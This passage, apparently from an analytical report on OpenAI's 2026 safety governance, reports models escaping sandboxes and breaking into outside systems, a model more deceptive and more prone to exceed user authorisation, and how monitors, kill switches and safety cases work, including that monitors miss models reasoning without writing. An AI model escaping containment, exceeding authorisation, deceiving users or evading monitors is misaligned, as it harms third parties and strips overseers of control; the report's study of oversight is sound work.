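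OpenAI's own account supports part of their complaint. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which models could use tools.

Under the September guidelines, the employees' objection could have gone into the written dissent, and the training team would have had to answer it. Executives who thought speed mattered more could still have approved the run, but they would have known that an auditor might one day read the dissent. That is a stronger deterrent than an email only they have seen.

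Frenkel and colleagues write that Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that models had left their test environments and attacked other systems, though OpenAI had the largest known number of troubling incidents.

### What OpenAI changed

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped the affected research and resumed it in stages. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. It put stronger barriers around any model-written software and separated risky work from the internet. OpenAI said these measures had caused its research great cost and delay.

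OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine what the model did and, where they can, its written reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff from three teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

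Under OpenAI's rule, people who want to continue must show that the alarm is false, whereas NASA engineers before the Challenger launch had to show that it was unsafe to fly. The rule still relies on staff to press the button, perhaps at three in the morning during an expensive run.

By November OpenAI had automated more of this. Its central halt system, Control Room, gives every research job an identity number and checks it whenever the job requests output from a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that the system blocks further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. Any research job in which models act as agents must also be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI had thus built part of its guidelines into software about six weeks after publishing them, which makes the rule much harder to leave unenforced. The software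 can confirm that someone approved a safety case, but not whether its argument is sound.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. The table shows how the work was divided by then.

| Task | What people do | What systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a training run | Staff write the safety case and the dissent, and senior leaders can each veto the run | Control Room blocks agent research that has no approved safety case |
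| Contain the model | Engineers design and repair the barriers | Sandboxes and isolated networks keep models off the live internet, and other models probe them for gaps |
| Notice trouble | On-call staff judge whether an alert is real | Monitors scan the model's activity and raise alerts |
| Stop a run | Staff can order a halt | Monitors can order one too, and Control Room enforces it |
| Move the model to the next stage | Reviewers decide whether the safeguards are sufficient | Tests supply evidence for the decision |

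The engineer's mismatch belongs in the last row, where people still make the decision. OpenAI says reviewers "may" take these decisions to the Safety Advisory Group and that the board's committee oversees them.

### How quickly the alarms worked

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the records of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If staff had taken their full 30 minutes to examine the alert before halting the run, they would still have stopped the models more than 29 hours before the break-in.

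That is encouraging, but the people who built the system knew what the July incident looked like. An incident on 20 September was a fairer test because nobody had planned it. A research model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI's barriers failed again about two months after the company began strengthening them, but the alarm worked well. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The incident supports using several layers of protection and shows a company giving up development time for safety.

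Stopping a run with Control Room takes seconds, so most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. False alarms could lengthen that delay. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 jobs a day and 1 per cent of harmless jobs set off an urgent alert. Staff would receive about ten false alerts a day, or roughly 600 for every real escape if one occurs every two months, and would soon expect each alert to be false. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many false alerts have led it to stop a job.

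The record also leaves out incidents the monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors work better when a model writes out its intentions. A model that reasons without writing would be harder to catch.

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. The cancellation is evidence that the company's safety programme is more than ceremonial, but it is not conclusive. A model that misleads its users is also a poor product, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI had released the predecessor less than a month earlier, so it probably lost less than usual by skipping a version. Cancelling a release would be harder if customers loved the model and it was dangerous only to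 other people.

### Whether the culture is broken

David Robinson, the former head of OpenAI's safety reports, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes his argument that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next without taking enough care. He blamed a culture of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence, and wrote that their approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

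Robinson said that AI companies should rely more on the safety expertise of other fields, such as aviation and nuclear power. He also said that, before building much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Although he sees the problem as cultural, neither change is a course in ethics or an appeal to individual engineers. Both changes match what SaferAI found in the frameworks, where companies had neglected existing governance methods and lacked methods for analysing the new risks.

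OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and expanding real-time monitoring to catch problems earlier in training. It said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had already done both.

The timing of OpenAI's measures partly supports Robinson's description. The company extended its monitoring after the July escape and stopped training again after the September one, so it was still solving problems as they arose. The safety case differs because staff must argue that a run is safe before any trouble appears. If OpenAI began refusing runs because the argument was weak, Robinson's description would fit the company less well. OpenAI has not said whether any leader has used the veto.

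Aviation experts could teach AI developers how to investigate near-misses and keep inspectors independent, but they could help less with uncertainty about what a new model will be able to do. An airline knows roughly how a wing fails, whereas OpenAI cites the unpredictable abilities of each new generation of models as a reason its safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft. Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX also shows that an industry can have this expertise and still let managers overrule it.

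Mowshowitz welcomed the September guidelines and thought fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. But he did not think completing every item would make a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because a list of known risks leaves out unknown ones. He also wanted OpenAI to count it as an incident whenever a model tries or intends to break out, even if a barrier stops it. Such a rule would let developers learn from near-misses, as aviation does.

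He also quoted a blunter objection from Sean Heelan, a security researcher. In Heelan's view, OpenAI assumes that its training must go ahead and tries to minimise incidents, whereas the public expects it to guarantee that training will not interfere with other people's systems before it trains at all. The dispute is about who should bear the risk while the methods are immature. Better monitoring would narrow it, because fewer incidents would reach outsiders, but monitoring cannot guarantee that none will.

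### The White House commitments

On 29 September, the day after publishing its guidelines, OpenAI signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies promised internal oversight teams, outside auditors and independent board committees.

These commitments address internal oversight and audit, the parts of governance that SaferAI found weakest. They may change more at Google and Meta, whose AI divisions scored 12 and 15 per cent for governance, than at OpenAI or Anthropic, which already had some of these arrangements. The accord deals only with organisational structure and includes no commitment to train anyone.

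On 16 November OpenAI signed its first agreements for outside assessment, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the accord. The assessors will be able to use some of the same resources as the company's researchers, including saved versions of models, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether training has encouraged models to work covertly against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

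The rules on publication matter as much as the access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms go some way towards the promise of non-interference that SaferAI could not find in any framework. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but objected that the agreements fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees, which followed a similar pledge by Anthropic.

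Apollo also can't publish something it learned by talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Under this rule, an assessor could probably publish what an engineer said about a version mismatch, because it could check by comparing the saved models. But if the two employees who wrote to executives before July had told an assessor about their warnings, it could have published their account only if it could see their emails or OpenAI confirmed the account.
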